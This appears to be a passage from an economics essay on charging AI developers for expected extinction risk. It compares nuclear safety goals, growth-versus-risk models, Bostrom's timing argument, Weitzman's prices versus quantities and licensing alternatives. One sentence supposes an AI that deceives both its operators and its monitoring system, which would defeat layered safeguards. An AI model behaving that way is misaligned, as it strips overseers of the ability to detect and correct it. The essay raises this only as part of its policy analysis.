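The closest comparison is the US goal for people living near a nuclear plant, because in an extinction each person's risk equals the probability of the event. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) derives the goal from a rule that reactors should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of dying in other accidents. A developer that met the goal would owe $41 billion a year under a charge that counts all lives, which is less than Anthropic's revenue. That charge would therefore hold Anthropic to roughly the NRC's safety goal for a power plant. A charge that counts only American lives would let Anthropic impose forty times as much risk on each person.

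But regulators also want accidents that kill many people to be much rarer than accidents that kill a few. The Dutch limit on an accident with n deaths is 0.001/n² a year, so an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely. For 100 deaths the limit is 1 in 10 million. For the deaths of all 8.2 billion people it would be about 1 in 67 sextillion (67 followed by 21 zeros). No engineer could demonstrate a risk that low, and the Dutch surely never had such a number in mind. A full risk charge is the same for one accident that kills a thousand people as for a thousand accidents that kill one each.

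The break-even probability also depends on the company's income, which is an odd basis for a safety standard. If an accident that kills 100 people counts as a loss of $1 billion, the owner of a reactor that sells $400 million of electricity a year could pay the full risk charge out of revenue until the chance of the accident reached 40% a year. The British minimum standard for the same accident is 1 in 100,000. The charge would still give the owner a reason to make every improvement that costs less than it saves, but the owner's ability to pay is a poor guide to how much danger the neighbours should have to live with. Compared with the British standard, the objection to an unaffordable charge on AI looks weaker, since the charge may be less strict than a nuclear regulator would be.

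In testimony reported by PC Gamer, Russell put the risk that people would accept much lower, at closer to 1 in 100 million a year. He said that nothing he had heard from company heads or other experts suggested that AI was anywhere near that level. If Anthropic could show that its systems were that safe, it would owe $820 million under a charge for all lives, or about 1% of its revenue, which it could easily afford.

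### Whether a developer could prove it

Nuclear engineers took a long time to learn how to show such things. According to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, they had no method for measuring the overall risk of an American reactor until 1975, when utilities had already been running reactors for well over a decade. When the commission's safety advisers proposed the first trial goals in 1980, they conceded that it was hard to show with high confidence that a reactor would melt much less often than once in 10,000 years. Earthquakes, sabotage and multiple failures made the calculation too uncertain. They therefore set a separate limit on how often a melted core should lead to a large release. If the probability of a melt is 1 in 10,000 and the containment fails in one melt out of ten, the probability of a release is 1 in 100,000.

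That way of reaching small numbers works only if one failure does not lead to the next. An AI system that deceives its operators might also deceive the system that monitors it, as in Weil's drug-trial example, and two safeguards would then give little more protection than one.

AI developers do not yet try to calculate such numbers. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) contrasts them with the aviation industry, where a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. AI developers usually specify a capability, such as helping a novice to make a biological weapon, and promise extra precautions when a model reaches it, but they do not specify how low the probability of a disaster must be. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored one developer's policy 7% for setting a risk tolerance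 because the policy never stated a maximum acceptable risk. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) concludes that nobody can yet build a full safety case (a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe to deploy) for models much more advanced than those of the time.

Uncertainty about the risk also keeps the charge high. If officials think the annual probability is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10 million, they would calculate the expected loss from the average, about 1 in 200. A developer whose system is extremely safe would then pay about half of what it would owe for a known risk of 1 in 100, until it could persuade officials that the system is safe. The charge is conditional, as its supporters say, but to meet the condition developers would need a science of risk measurement that does not exist yet. Soares would not count this against the charge, since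 he thinks developers should stop because they have "no idea what they're doing".

### Those who would not sell permission

Other campaigners want a legal ban that developers cannot lift by paying. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement calls for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at essentially all mental tasks, until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". It had more than 71,000 signatures by July 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists signatories as different as Hinton, a pioneer of AI, and the political strategist Steve Bannon.

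The same two conditions appear in *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a 2026 text published by the Future of Life Institute and circulated by campaigners under the heading *Say No To Reckless AI*. In an accompanying poll, 69% of respondents agreed with a prohibition on those terms and 9% disagreed. The declaration also contains some of what Weil wants. It would make developers liable for inadequate safety controls and add criminal penalties for executives whose systems cause catastrophic harm.

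A charge lets a developer proceed if it can cover the expected loss, whereas the prohibition disregards revenue and requires scientists in general to agree that the system is safe. The belief of the developer's own engineers, or of one insurer, would not be enough. The requirement of public support also deals with the refusal problem in a way that Soares's trade cannot, because a majority can agree on behalf of everyone, as it does with other laws, and nobody has to buy out the last objector. But "broad scientific consensus" does not tell a developer how safe its system must be, and halving the risk would save a developer money under a charge but not under the prohibition.

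Scher and colleagues have drafted a treaty that would enact such a prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 required, and restricts research that could lead to superintelligence. People could keep using existing models. The halt might last for decades, and the conditions for ending it could include a years-long record of solving problems in making AI do what people intend. Scher and colleagues concede that bans are not usually the best way to deal with dangerous technologies. They make an exception for superintelligence because a mistake would be irreversible and nobody, including regulators, knows how to make it safe.

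They also doubt that case-by-case judgements of risk would be enough. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. In that scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 40%. The figures are illustrative, but they show why someone who starts from a high estimate may not want to rely on assessors' judgements for either a cap or a charge.

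The two camps also disagree about timing. Weil's damages depend on near misses, and Weil doubts that a ban could pass in the United States or be enforced worldwide. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants governments to act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Soares belongs partly to both camps. He regards the charge as the principled answer, but according to the blogger thezvi, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, he also backed the 2025 statement, though he would have worded it differently. For someone who thinks the risk is 10% or more, the choice between a charge and a prohibition makes no practical difference today. It would matter if the risk fell far enough for a rich developer to pay the charge while most scientists, or most of the public, still wanted the developer to wait.

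## The view that the charge is too high because it ignores AI's benefits

A full risk charge counts AI's potential harms but not its potential benefits. The commenter who calculated the $100 billion charge in 2023 raised this with Soares, arguing that unless developers could pay with a share of their future wealth, an unaffordable premium might block an action with a 0.38% chance of destroying the world and a 99% chance of creating a permanent utopia.

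If a life is valued at $10 million, a 0.38% chance of death costs each person $38,000, or $312 trillion for everyone alive. No developer could pay a charge that large. But if people valued the chance of utopia at more than $38,000 each, they would want the developer to go ahead. The charge would stop the developer only because it had no way to collect what that chance was worth to them.

Soares's principle does not clearly rule out this gamble. He wanted each person to prefer having both the risk and the payment to having neither, and someone who expects utopia might accept the risk without payment. Charging the developer for the whole expected loss is stricter, because the developer must pay even for risks that people might have accepted anyway. Still, the example assumes much of what is in dispute, because the commenter picked the 99% for the sake of argument.

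### Subtracting the benefits

A company's revenue measures what it captures, which is usually less than what society gains. Some customers would have paid more than the price, and some people benefit without being customers at all, such as a patient whose doctors find a cure with the help of AI. Call the yearly value of these gains the external benefit, E. The net charge, N, is the external cost minus the external benefit:

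N = p × L − E

The polluter in the earlier example earns $50,000 and closes because its full risk charge is $100,000. Suppose it makes a medicine worth $80,000 more to patients than they pay for it. Society then gains $130,000 from the plant and loses $100,000 on average, so the plant should stay open. It would stay open under a net charge of $20,000, which is the full charge minus the patients' $80,000 gain.

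Economists do not normally deduct customers' gains from a pollution tax. A factory that pays for each ton of smoke cuts its output a little, starting with the goods that customers value least, and customers keep their gains on the rest. The deduction matters when the choice is all or nothing, as when a developer decides whether to train a new model. If a fee stops the training run, customers lose everything they would have gained from that model.

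If the benefits, E, are larger than the expected loss, the net charge is negative and the government owes the developer money. Few governments would pay a company for exposing the public to a small risk of extinction, so the minimum charge would probably be zero. But then a developer whose benefits comfortably exceeded the expected loss would pay nothing, and would save no money by making its models safer. The government would have to either pay such developers more as their risk fell or rely on some other rule for safety.

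### How much of the value innovators keep

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value of their innovations. This is the best-known estimate of the gap between what innovators earn and what society gains.

Nordhaus treated an innovation as a fall in the cost of production. The innovator keeps part of the saving as extra profit until competitors copy the idea, and the rest reaches customers as lower prices. He used data on profits and productivity in American business outside farming from 1948 to 2001 to estimate that innovators at first kept about 7% of the saving, and that this extra profit shrank by about 20% a year. The saving itself lasts much longer, so the innovator's share of the total falls to 2.2%.

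If Anthropic's $68 billion of revenue were 2.2% of the value it creates, that value would be about $3.1 trillion a year. Dividing this by the $3.4 quadrillion loss for US lives gives a break-even probability of about 1 in 1,100, up from about 1 in 50,000. But at an annual probability of 0.1%, the company still could not afford the charge. The full risk charge would be $3.4 trillion, and subtracting the $3 trillion of value that goes to other people would leave a net charge of about $380 billion, more than five times Anthropic's revenue.

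The calculation is generous to Anthropic because it treats revenue as captured surplus. Nordhaus measured profit beyond the normal return on investment, whereas most of Anthropic's revenue pays for chips, electricity and staff that could have produced something else. Applying the 2.2% to its adjusted operating profit of $10 billion gives a total benefit of about $450 billion and a break-even probability of roughly 1 in 7,500. Applying it to the unadjusted result, a loss, would imply that Claude's value to society is negative. A ratio based on half a century of profits across a whole economy is a poor guide to one young company still spending heavily to grow. The ratio also covers productivity gains from public research or from no identifiable innovator, which makes the average share look smaller.

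The comparison with US lives is also biased because the $3.1 trillion includes gains to Anthropic's customers in other countries, while the $3.4 quadrillion excludes deaths there. If both figures cover the whole world, the break-even probability is about 1 in 27,000, compared with 1 in 1.2 million when only revenue is counted.

Most importantly, the $3.1 trillion comes from models that Anthropic has already built. A fee on new training runs would leave those models on sale. The fee should be weighed against the benefit the next model would add, which is hard to estimate from past revenue, especially if that model might transform the economy.

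### How much risk faster growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 working paper published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024, the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for much faster growth.

In his first model, society can run an advanced AI for as many years as it likes. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption by a proportion g and carries a probability δ of extinction. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. One more year of AI gives each person a gain worth g and costs them, on average, δ × v. Society should therefore keep the AI running until

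v = g / δ

For an average American, a year of life is worth around $250,000, or about six times the roughly $40,000 a person consumes in a year. Jones assumed that the economy would grow 10% a year with AI, far above the usual 2%. If the yearly existential risk is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% growth, so the AI is worth switching on. If the risk is 2%, the loss rises to 12%, and society should never switch it on. He stressed that he had made up both risks to illustrate the trade-off.

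How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. When γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, so well-being approaches a limit however rich people become. As people get richer, they have less to gain from further growth and more to lose by dying, and v rises faster with wealth when γ is higher. With a yearly risk of 1% and a γ of 1, Jones found that society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times richer and carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With a γ of 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%.

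Jones's second model is closer to the utopia example. Society faces the whole risk once, when it adopts the AI, and enjoys the benefits afterwards if it survives. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite consumption at once | Infinite consumption and lives twice as long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
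| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little well-being when γ is 2 or more. With a γ of 2, an average American already has six-sevenths of the most well-being that consumption could bring. Unlimited wealth would add the last seventh, so people should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of dying to get it. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would close part of that gap anyway, which in Jones's calculation halves the limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%.

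Longer lives change the answer because a person can enjoy only so much consumption in a year, but a second century of life may be as good as the first. Jones supposed that AI halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, which doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The gains from medicine and the losses from extinction can both be measured in years of life, so they trade off directly. If nobody discounts the future, doubling everyone's life expectancy is worth accepting up to a 50% risk of extinction.

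Caring more about the future can therefore either raise or lower Jones's limit. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption but no increase in lifespans, a lower discount rate cuts the limit from 7.1% to 3.1%, because society is risking a future that now counts for more. If AI also doubles lifespans, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because many future generations would enjoy the longer lives.

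All the limits in the table are well above 0.38%. On Jones's assumptions, then, the commenter was right that a charge could block a gamble worth taking. Jones left out some reasons for caution, and said so. His model treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, which many people would reject. It also omits the option of waiting until the AI is safer. (Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, took up the separate matter of spending on safety.)

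### Why a similar model gives a much lower limit

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, used much the same method and reached a far more cautious result. They imagined a benevolent planner deciding whether humanity should develop transformative AI, meaning AI that does every economically valuable task better than people. In their main case, the economy grows by 30% a year with the technology and 1.75% without it, the planner discounts the future at 3%, and extra consumption loses value at a rate of 1.5 on Jones's scale. The planner would accept an immediate extinction risk of at most 0.28%, and so would reject a 0.38% risk in exchange for such growth.

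They also considered an annual risk that rises towards a ceiling as the economy grows. The results for that case are easier to compare with an annual charge.

| How fast extra consumption loses value (γ) | Highest acceptable one-time risk | Highest acceptable ceiling on the yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 1 in 60 |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 1 in 11,000 |
| 2 | 0.001% | 1 in 2.8 million |

The middle figure of 1 in 11,000 a year falls between Anthropic's two break-even probabilities for US lives, 1 in 50,000 on revenue alone and 1 in 1,100 with the Nordhaus adjustment.

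In some settings the planner prefers not to develop the technology at all. With a γ of 2 and a 0.003% chance of immediate extinction, the planner refuses at every growth rate and discount rate that Growiec and Prettner tried, even if the AI would pose no danger afterwards. In their main case, the planner also refuses if the yearly risk keeps rising with consumption and never levels off. If extinction is certain, the planner goes ahead only if it is at least 196 years away. But when γ is 0.7 and growth is fast enough, well-being has no limit and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

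Growiec and Prettner disagree with Jones mostly because they place a higher value on life. They measure well-being from a bare minimum of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. With a γ of 1.5, this makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption, or $17 million for an American who consumes $40,000 a year. Jones values a year of life at 6 years of consumption, based on what Americans accept in return for small risks to their lives. Using Jones's value in Growiec and Prettner's main case, with everything else unchanged, raises the acceptable one-time risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

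So the 0.28% is weak evidence against the gamble for anyone who accepts the usual $10 million for a life. But one could defend a higher value when the risk is extinction. Growiec and Prettner point out that people may tolerate a risk to themselves more readily than the same risk to humanity, because their children can outlive them only in the first case.

### Surgery for a fatal condition

If longer lives are the main benefit, people who are already old or ill have the most to gain from developing AI quickly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to draw attention to extinction risk, built an argument on this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares humanity to a heart patient who must choose between a dangerous operation and a disease that will otherwise kill them. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

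Bostrom assumed that people alive today have 40 more years to live on average. If medicine gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400. Launching superintelligence at once, with a probability x of killing everybody, lengthens the average life if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

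The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objected that these sums count only people alive now, although extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. If those generations matter as much as the present one, and AI brings wealth but not longer lives, Jones's limit falls towards zero. Bostrom had chosen to leave future generations out. According to a note at the head of an online version, an overall judgement would have to include other important factors.

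Haggstrom also doubted that people want what Bostrom's calculations assume. He thought most people would probably reject even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in exchange for a chance to live to 1,000, because many care about their children or want the world to go on. When a reader made a similar point online, Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences, but replied that wanting to protect one's children is a reason to wait, while wanting to save one's parents is a reason to hurry.

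Haggstrom's remaining objection was about consent. He would not require everyone on Earth to agree, but he thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority. Consent also matters for the net charge, because a developer that deducts the benefits of longer life from its bill is compensating people in a form they did not choose. Someone who places no value on those benefits still bears the risk.

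### What ten years of waiting would cost

Bostrom's 97% and the utopia objection both compare having the technology now with never having it. But developers stopped by a charge this year may be able to build the same AI later. Most of its benefits would then be delayed rather than lost, so the risk should be weighed against the value of having them sooner.

Suppose that the chance of utopia now is worth $100,000 to each person. The 0.38% risk costs each person $38,000, so going ahead is better than never going ahead. But society could also wait ten years. At a 3% discount rate, the same utopia ten years later is worth about $74,000 today, so waiting costs each person about $26,000. Waiting also gives engineers time to reduce the risk. If they halve it, each person saves $19,000, which is less than the cost of waiting. If they cut it by three-quarters, each person saves $28,500, and waiting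 is better. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if it removes at least two-thirds of the risk.

That leaves out the people who would die during the delay and never reach utopia. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 620 million people would die in ten years, or 7.6% of everyone alive. Including the chance of being one of them raises the average cost of waiting to about $31,000, so the delay would have to remove about four-fifths of the risk to be worthwhile. The example also leaves out a consideration in favor of delay, since a catastrophe in ten years is less bad than one today because people will have lived those ten years.

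The same comparison reduces Bostrom's 97% to about 22%. In his model, people die at a constant 2.5% a year before superintelligence arrives, so 22% of them would die during a ten-year wait. If the wait removed all the danger, it would lengthen the average life whenever the risk of launching now was above about 22%. But the 2.5% rate is too high for a short delay. The actual death rate is about 0.76% a year, because most people alive today will live well beyond the next ten years. At that rate, the threshold is about 7%.

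Bostrom accepts that launching later may be better, and most of his paper is about how long to wait. If p is the current risk, r the rate at which research reduces it, m₀ the yearly death rate today and m₁ the rate afterwards, waiting is worthwhile as long as

p × (m₀ + r) > m₀ − m₁

If the death rate is 2.5% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, developers should launch immediately when the risk is below about 19%. If the risk starts at 50%, they should wait about nine years. Using the actual death rate lowers the 19% threshold to about 6%. By this test, a risk of 0.38% is too small to justify any wait, unless research could remove most of it within a few months.

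*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extended Jones's first model to include a six-month pause that lowers the yearly existential risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most cases the pause did slightly more harm than good, because it delayed growth and reduced risk only slightly. It helped, by up to about 3% of the value of the future, when the benefit of extra consumption declined more slowly as people got richer and either the discount rate was low or the pause lowered the risk to 0.9%. Houlden also allowed the economy to grow by 2% a year without AI. In the most affected case, this cut the time society should run the AI from 37 years to 15, because people could have some growth without accepting the danger.

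Other dangers continue while AI is delayed. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised at how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept an extinction risk of a few per cent. That result is more plausible if the world is already dangerous and AI would make it safer. Growiec and Prettner suggest that humanity would survive at least a few hundred thousand years if it faced only natural hazards, and that nuclear and biological weapons might shorten this by a factor of ten or a hundred. If that means 3,000 to 30,000 years, a ten-year delay carries an extinction risk of roughly 0.03% to 0.3%. The upper figure is close to the 0.38% in the utopia example, though AI could also make those weapons more dangerous.

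The timing of a charge also matters. Bostrom wants developers to move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, and then perhaps pause for months or a few years before releasing it widely, because they learn most about safety from testing the real system. Trout's fee on training runs would slow the stage Bostrom wants to speed up. A charge on deployment would fit Bostrom's plan better, but it would come too late if a model could do serious damage during testing.

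Bostrom also lists ways a pause could go wrong. Work might move to less careful countries or secret military projects, or chips might accumulate and cause a sudden jump in capability when the pause ends. A temporary halt might also become permanent. An unaffordable charge would have the same effect if it permanently excluded developers. People would then lose the benefits altogether, and comparing AI now with no AI would be the right test after all.

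## The view that rules or licences should replace the charge

A regulator who knew how dangerous a model was could allow or forbid it, as drug regulators do with new medicines. It is therefore unclear what a charge would add, especially since a charge for extinction risk would often stop a developer just as a refusal would.

### Weil's dilemma

Weil advocated carbon taxes before working on AI, but told the AXRP podcast that the idea does not carry over. If a regulator could measure a model's risk perfectly at release, a tax might work well, but the regulator could then just decide whether to permit the release. Weil thinks regulators cannot measure the risk, so nobody can set the tax.

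Weil allowed one exception. Even a regulator who knew the risk might want a tax, because of "uncertainty about what the benefits of the system are". Suppose two models each carry a 1 in 50,000 annual probability of causing extinction, an expected loss of $68 billion counting only US lives. One would earn its developer $100 billion after other costs, and the other $20 billion. A regulator who cannot tell which is which has to allow both or forbid both. If the regulator instead charged $68 billion, the first developer would pay and the second would stop, and the regulator would not need to know what either model was worth. This works only if earnings are a fair guide to benefits. If the second model would mainly help people who never pay for it, the charge might stop the more beneficial model.

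The dilemma also overlooks regulators who can measure something other than the risk itself. The economist Martin Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) gives the example of open-pit mines that pollute nearby waterways. Nobody can record how much pollutant seeps into the ground, but an inspector can easily check whether a mine uses a particular control technology. When a pass-fail test is cheap but continuous measurement is expensive, Weitzman wrote, a price may be at a great disadvantage from the start. An inspector could likewise check whether a developer keeps a model off the internet during training, without knowing the probability of a disaster. But mining engineers know roughly how much pollution their equipment prevents, whereas nobody knows how much any such precaution for AI reduces the risk of extinction.

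### Weitzman's comparison of prices and quantities

Weitzman's "Prices vs. Quantities" is the classic treatment of when a regulator should set a price and when it should set a quantity. If the regulator has full information, the choice makes no difference, because for each quantity there is a price that leads firms to produce it. The choice matters when the regulator is unsure what compliance will cost.

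Weitzman described the regulated activity as producing something good, such as clean air. Let q be the amount, C(q) the cost of producing it and B(q) the benefit. Under a price, a firm keeps cleaning until one more unit would cost more than the price, so the amount depends on costs that the regulator cannot see. Under a quota, the regulator knows the amount but may have ordered too much or too little for what it turns out to cost. The advantage of the price over the quota is approximately

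Δ = σ²B″ / (2C″²) + σ² / (2C″)

Here Δ is the expected gain, in money, from using the price, and σ² is the average squared error in the regulator's estimate of the cost of one more unit. C″ is the rate at which that cost rises as the firm produces more. B″ is the rate at which the benefit of one more unit changes, and it is negative because each extra unit of clean air is worth less than the last. The price is better when C″ is larger than the size of B″, and the quota is better when C″ is smaller.

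Suppose each ton of smoke a factory removes costs $1,000 more than the one before, and the regulator's estimate of the cost of a ton is $2,000 too high or too low. The table shows what happens when the estimate is too high.

| Fall in benefit with each further ton | Ideal response | Response to a price | Response to a quota | Average advantage of the price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 1.3 tons more | 2 tons more | No change | $1,000 |
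| $5,000 | 0.3 tons more | 2 tons more | No change | −$8,000 |

Under the price, the factory removes two more tons in both cases, because it considers only its own costs. That is close to ideal when benefits change slowly, but far too much when they change quickly. If the factory's costs had been higher than expected, it would have stopped two tons short, and with quickly changing benefits those missing tons would have been worth a great deal.

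A benefit that falls steeply as the air gets cleaner is the same as a harm that rises steeply as it gets dirtier. One of Weitzman's examples is the amount of pollution that makes a river just unfit for swimming. Another is an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of flights. Ordering airlines to supply them wastes money, since some could do it more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few planes. Weitzman also noted that a price can be disastrously worse than a quota if the benefit of each extra unit changes sharply or its cost barely changes, but can be enormously better only in a rare combination of circumstances.

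The danger from AI may be small until systems become too capable for people to control, and then rise abruptly. In that case, a limit set below that point would be safer than a tax on each increment of capability, because the regulator would have to guess how far developers would go under the tax. If progress turned out to be cheap, they would pay the tax and pass the dangerous point.

But the answer changes if the regulator can act on the probability of extinction itself. Each extra one-in-a-million chance costs the same $3.4 billion in US lives, whether the risk is already high or low. B″ is then zero, and the formula favours the price. A developer that paid this price would make whatever safety improvements were worth their cost, and it knows those costs better than any official does. This weakens the first half of Weil's dilemma, because even a regulator who could measure the risk perfectly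 would have a reason to charge for it if they did not know what safety costs. The argument for a limit better suits regulators who can observe only capability or computing power and must use it as a stand-in for risk.

### Where the formula breaks down

Weitzman derived the formula on the assumption that the regulator's errors about cost are small and that costs and benefits follow smooth curves near the best amount. For AI, even informed people's estimates of the risk differ by factors of hundreds or more. Uncertainty about benefits, which here means uncertainty about how much harm a precaution prevents, does not appear in the formula at all, because with small errors and smooth curves it hurts both methods equally. For extinction, that is the main thing in dispute. (Weitzman's later work on catastrophes dealt with how to value such losses.)

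Uncertainty about benefits does matter if it is linked to costs. Weitzman showed in a footnote that a quota gains an advantage when the costs and benefits of compliance tend to be high together. If the models that are hardest to make safe are also the most dangerous, a price fixed in advance would lead developers to do the least safety work where it is most valuable. A charge that officials recalculated for each model would avoid this, provided they could tell which models were dangerous.

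The assumption of smooth curves is also doubtful. Weitzman noted that without them, there may be no price that leads a firm to choose certain amounts. A developer deciding whether to train a frontier model may be in that position. It trains the model at one fee and abandons the project at a slightly higher one, and no fee in between produces a moderate amount of training. Weitzman also assumed that regulators live with a mistake only until they can revise the price or the quota, which they could not do after an extinction.

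He also found that the advantage of a price grows with the number of independent producers, because under a single price firms that can comply cheaply do more and firms with higher costs do less. This point has little force here, since the frontier has only a handful of developers and they use similar methods.

### The all-or-nothing problem

A small change in the estimated risk can decide whether a full risk charge closes a developer. Anthropic's break-even probability for US lives, on revenue of $68 billion, is 1 in 50,000. The company would operate at 1 in 51,000, where the charge is $66.7 billion, and close at 1 in 49,000, where it is $69.4 billion, although nobody could tell those two probabilities apart.

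Far above the break-even probability, the opposite happens, and large changes in risk have no effect on what the company can do.

| Annual probability | Charge for US lives | Multiple of revenue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.4 trillion | 50 | Closed |
| 1 in 2,000 | $1.7 trillion | 25 | Closed |
| 1 in 32,000 | $106 billion | 1.6 | Closed |
| 1 in 64,000 | $53 billion | 0.8 | Open |
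| 1 in 128,000 | $27 billion | 0.4 | Open |

Halving the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would reduce the expected loss by $1.7 trillion a year. The developer would gain nothing, because it was never going to pay the $3.4 trillion charge. The developer would have to halve the risk six times before it could open, and if each halving cost $5 billion, it would have to spend $30 billion before earning anything. Investors might fund all six halvings if they thought the sixth was achievable, but they would not fund the first alone.

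This is a serious weakness in the charge as an incentive, though a licence has it too. If the regulator granted licences at 1 in 50,000, the first five halvings would be just as unprofitable. Small errors near that threshold would also matter more to the developer under a licence. At 1 in 51,000, a licensed developer would keep the whole $68 billion to cover its costs, and at 1 in 49,000 it would get none of it. Under the charge, a developer at 1 in 51,000 has only $1.3 billion left, so it has much less to gain from shifting the estimate slightly to get past the threshold. It would still gain from greatly understating the risk, since convincing officials that the risk was 1 in 500,000 would save it about $60 billion.

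A mistaken closure near the break-even point also costs society fairly little. A company that closes at a risk of 1 in 49,000 gives up $68 billion of revenue and spares the public an expected loss of $69.4 billion. The mistake costs society a lot only if the model's benefits are much larger than its revenue.

### When developers are more optimistic than regulators

Weitzman's regulator is unsure about costs, whereas Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, examined a regulator who does not know what developers believe about the risk.

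Their model has one developer, N households and two periods. The more people use the AI system, the more harm it does to everyone else. In the first period, the developer can release it to everybody or test it on a sample of users, and a larger sample is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer releases it to everybody or withdraws it. The developer suffers the harm only as one of N + 1 people, so without regulation it will release some systems that leave society worse off.

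If the developer and the regulator agree about the risk, a tax equal to the actual damage solves the problem. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that developers are more optimistic than everyone else, and that the regulator cannot see how optimistic they are. An optimistic developer expects a small tax bill and takes too much risk. Suppose the regulator puts the probability of extinction at 1 in 50,000 and the developer puts it at 1 in 5 million. Even if someone could collect a tax of $3.4 quadrillion after an extinction, the developer would calculate its expected cost as $680 million, while the regulator would calculate it as $68 billion.

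A charge in advance avoids most of this, because the developer pays according to the regulator's estimate, whatever the developer believes. In the model, the charge still falls slightly short, because an optimistic developer underestimates the harm it will suffer itself. For the decision to release, correcting this in a population of 340 million would add at most about $200 to a charge of $68 billion.

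The bigger difficulty is with testing. An optimistic developer expects good results from a test, so it overvalues the test and exposes too many people to it. The regulator could correct this with a higher tax on testing if it knew what the developer believed. But optimistic developers would pretend to be pessimistic to avoid the higher tax.

Guerreiro and colleagues then worked out the best tax per user that a regulator could set without knowing developers' beliefs. In the second period, the tax is zero if the system benefits society on balance. If it does not, the tax takes all of the developer's revenue, which is effectively a ban. In the first period, a single rate has to suit developers with different beliefs, so it is right only on average. They recommend an approval process instead. The regulator first allows a full release or orders a test with a maximum number of users. After a test,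 it approves the system or withdraws it. In the model, this achieves the best possible result, even when the law prevents a developer from owing more than its revenue. They point to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, which has let firms test new financial products on small groups of customers since 2015. More than 50 financial regulators have copied this approach.

The model fits financial products much better than it fits extinction. It assumes that the regulator can undo a release and so prevent further harm, but a test of a superintelligent system might itself be the catastrophe. Even a test that ended safely would be weak evidence about the risk of a rare disaster. A year's trial would end safely 99% of the time if the annual probability of extinction were 1 in 100, and 99.998% of the time if it were 1 in 50,000. Regulators would therefore learn almost nothing from a safe year about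 which probability was right.

The regulator in the model also knows how much users value the system, which removes the uncertainty about benefits that Weil considered a possible reason for a tax. The "best possible result" is best according to the regulator's beliefs, which in the model are also society's beliefs. If the developer is right about the risk and the regulator is wrong, requiring approval will put the regulator's mistake into effect at least as reliably as a tax would.

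### Measurement and leakage

Any tax or licence has to depend on something officials can observe. Faivre and Cen consider taxing AI systems above a certain size, measured for example by training computation or parameters (the adjustable values inside a model). They call such thresholds brittle because companies would reorganise their work to stay just below them. It is also unclear who the developer is when one company adapts another's model. Faivre and Cen discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests, but warn that firms might pass the tests while hardly changing the underlying risk. These ways of avoiding a tax would also work against a licensing office.

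Faivre and Cen think a tax on unusually high profits may be an appropriate response to the dangers of large models. Officials can measure profits more easily than risk, and such a tax would fall on the companies that gain most. But, like a flat fine, it would not reward a developer for making its models safer.

They also warn of leakage, meaning that companies could move data centres, training or reported profits to places with lower taxes. A small tax increase may cause a company to relocate altogether instead of cutting back a little. Governments could limit this by adopting the tax together. A licence has the same problem, since a developer who cannot get permission in one country has good reason to seek it in another. In *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) considered several governments that each regulate pollution affecting the others. He concluded that when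 their uncertainties are independent, each should still choose between a price and a quantity by his original rule. So harm that crosses borders is not in itself a reason to replace a charge with a limit.

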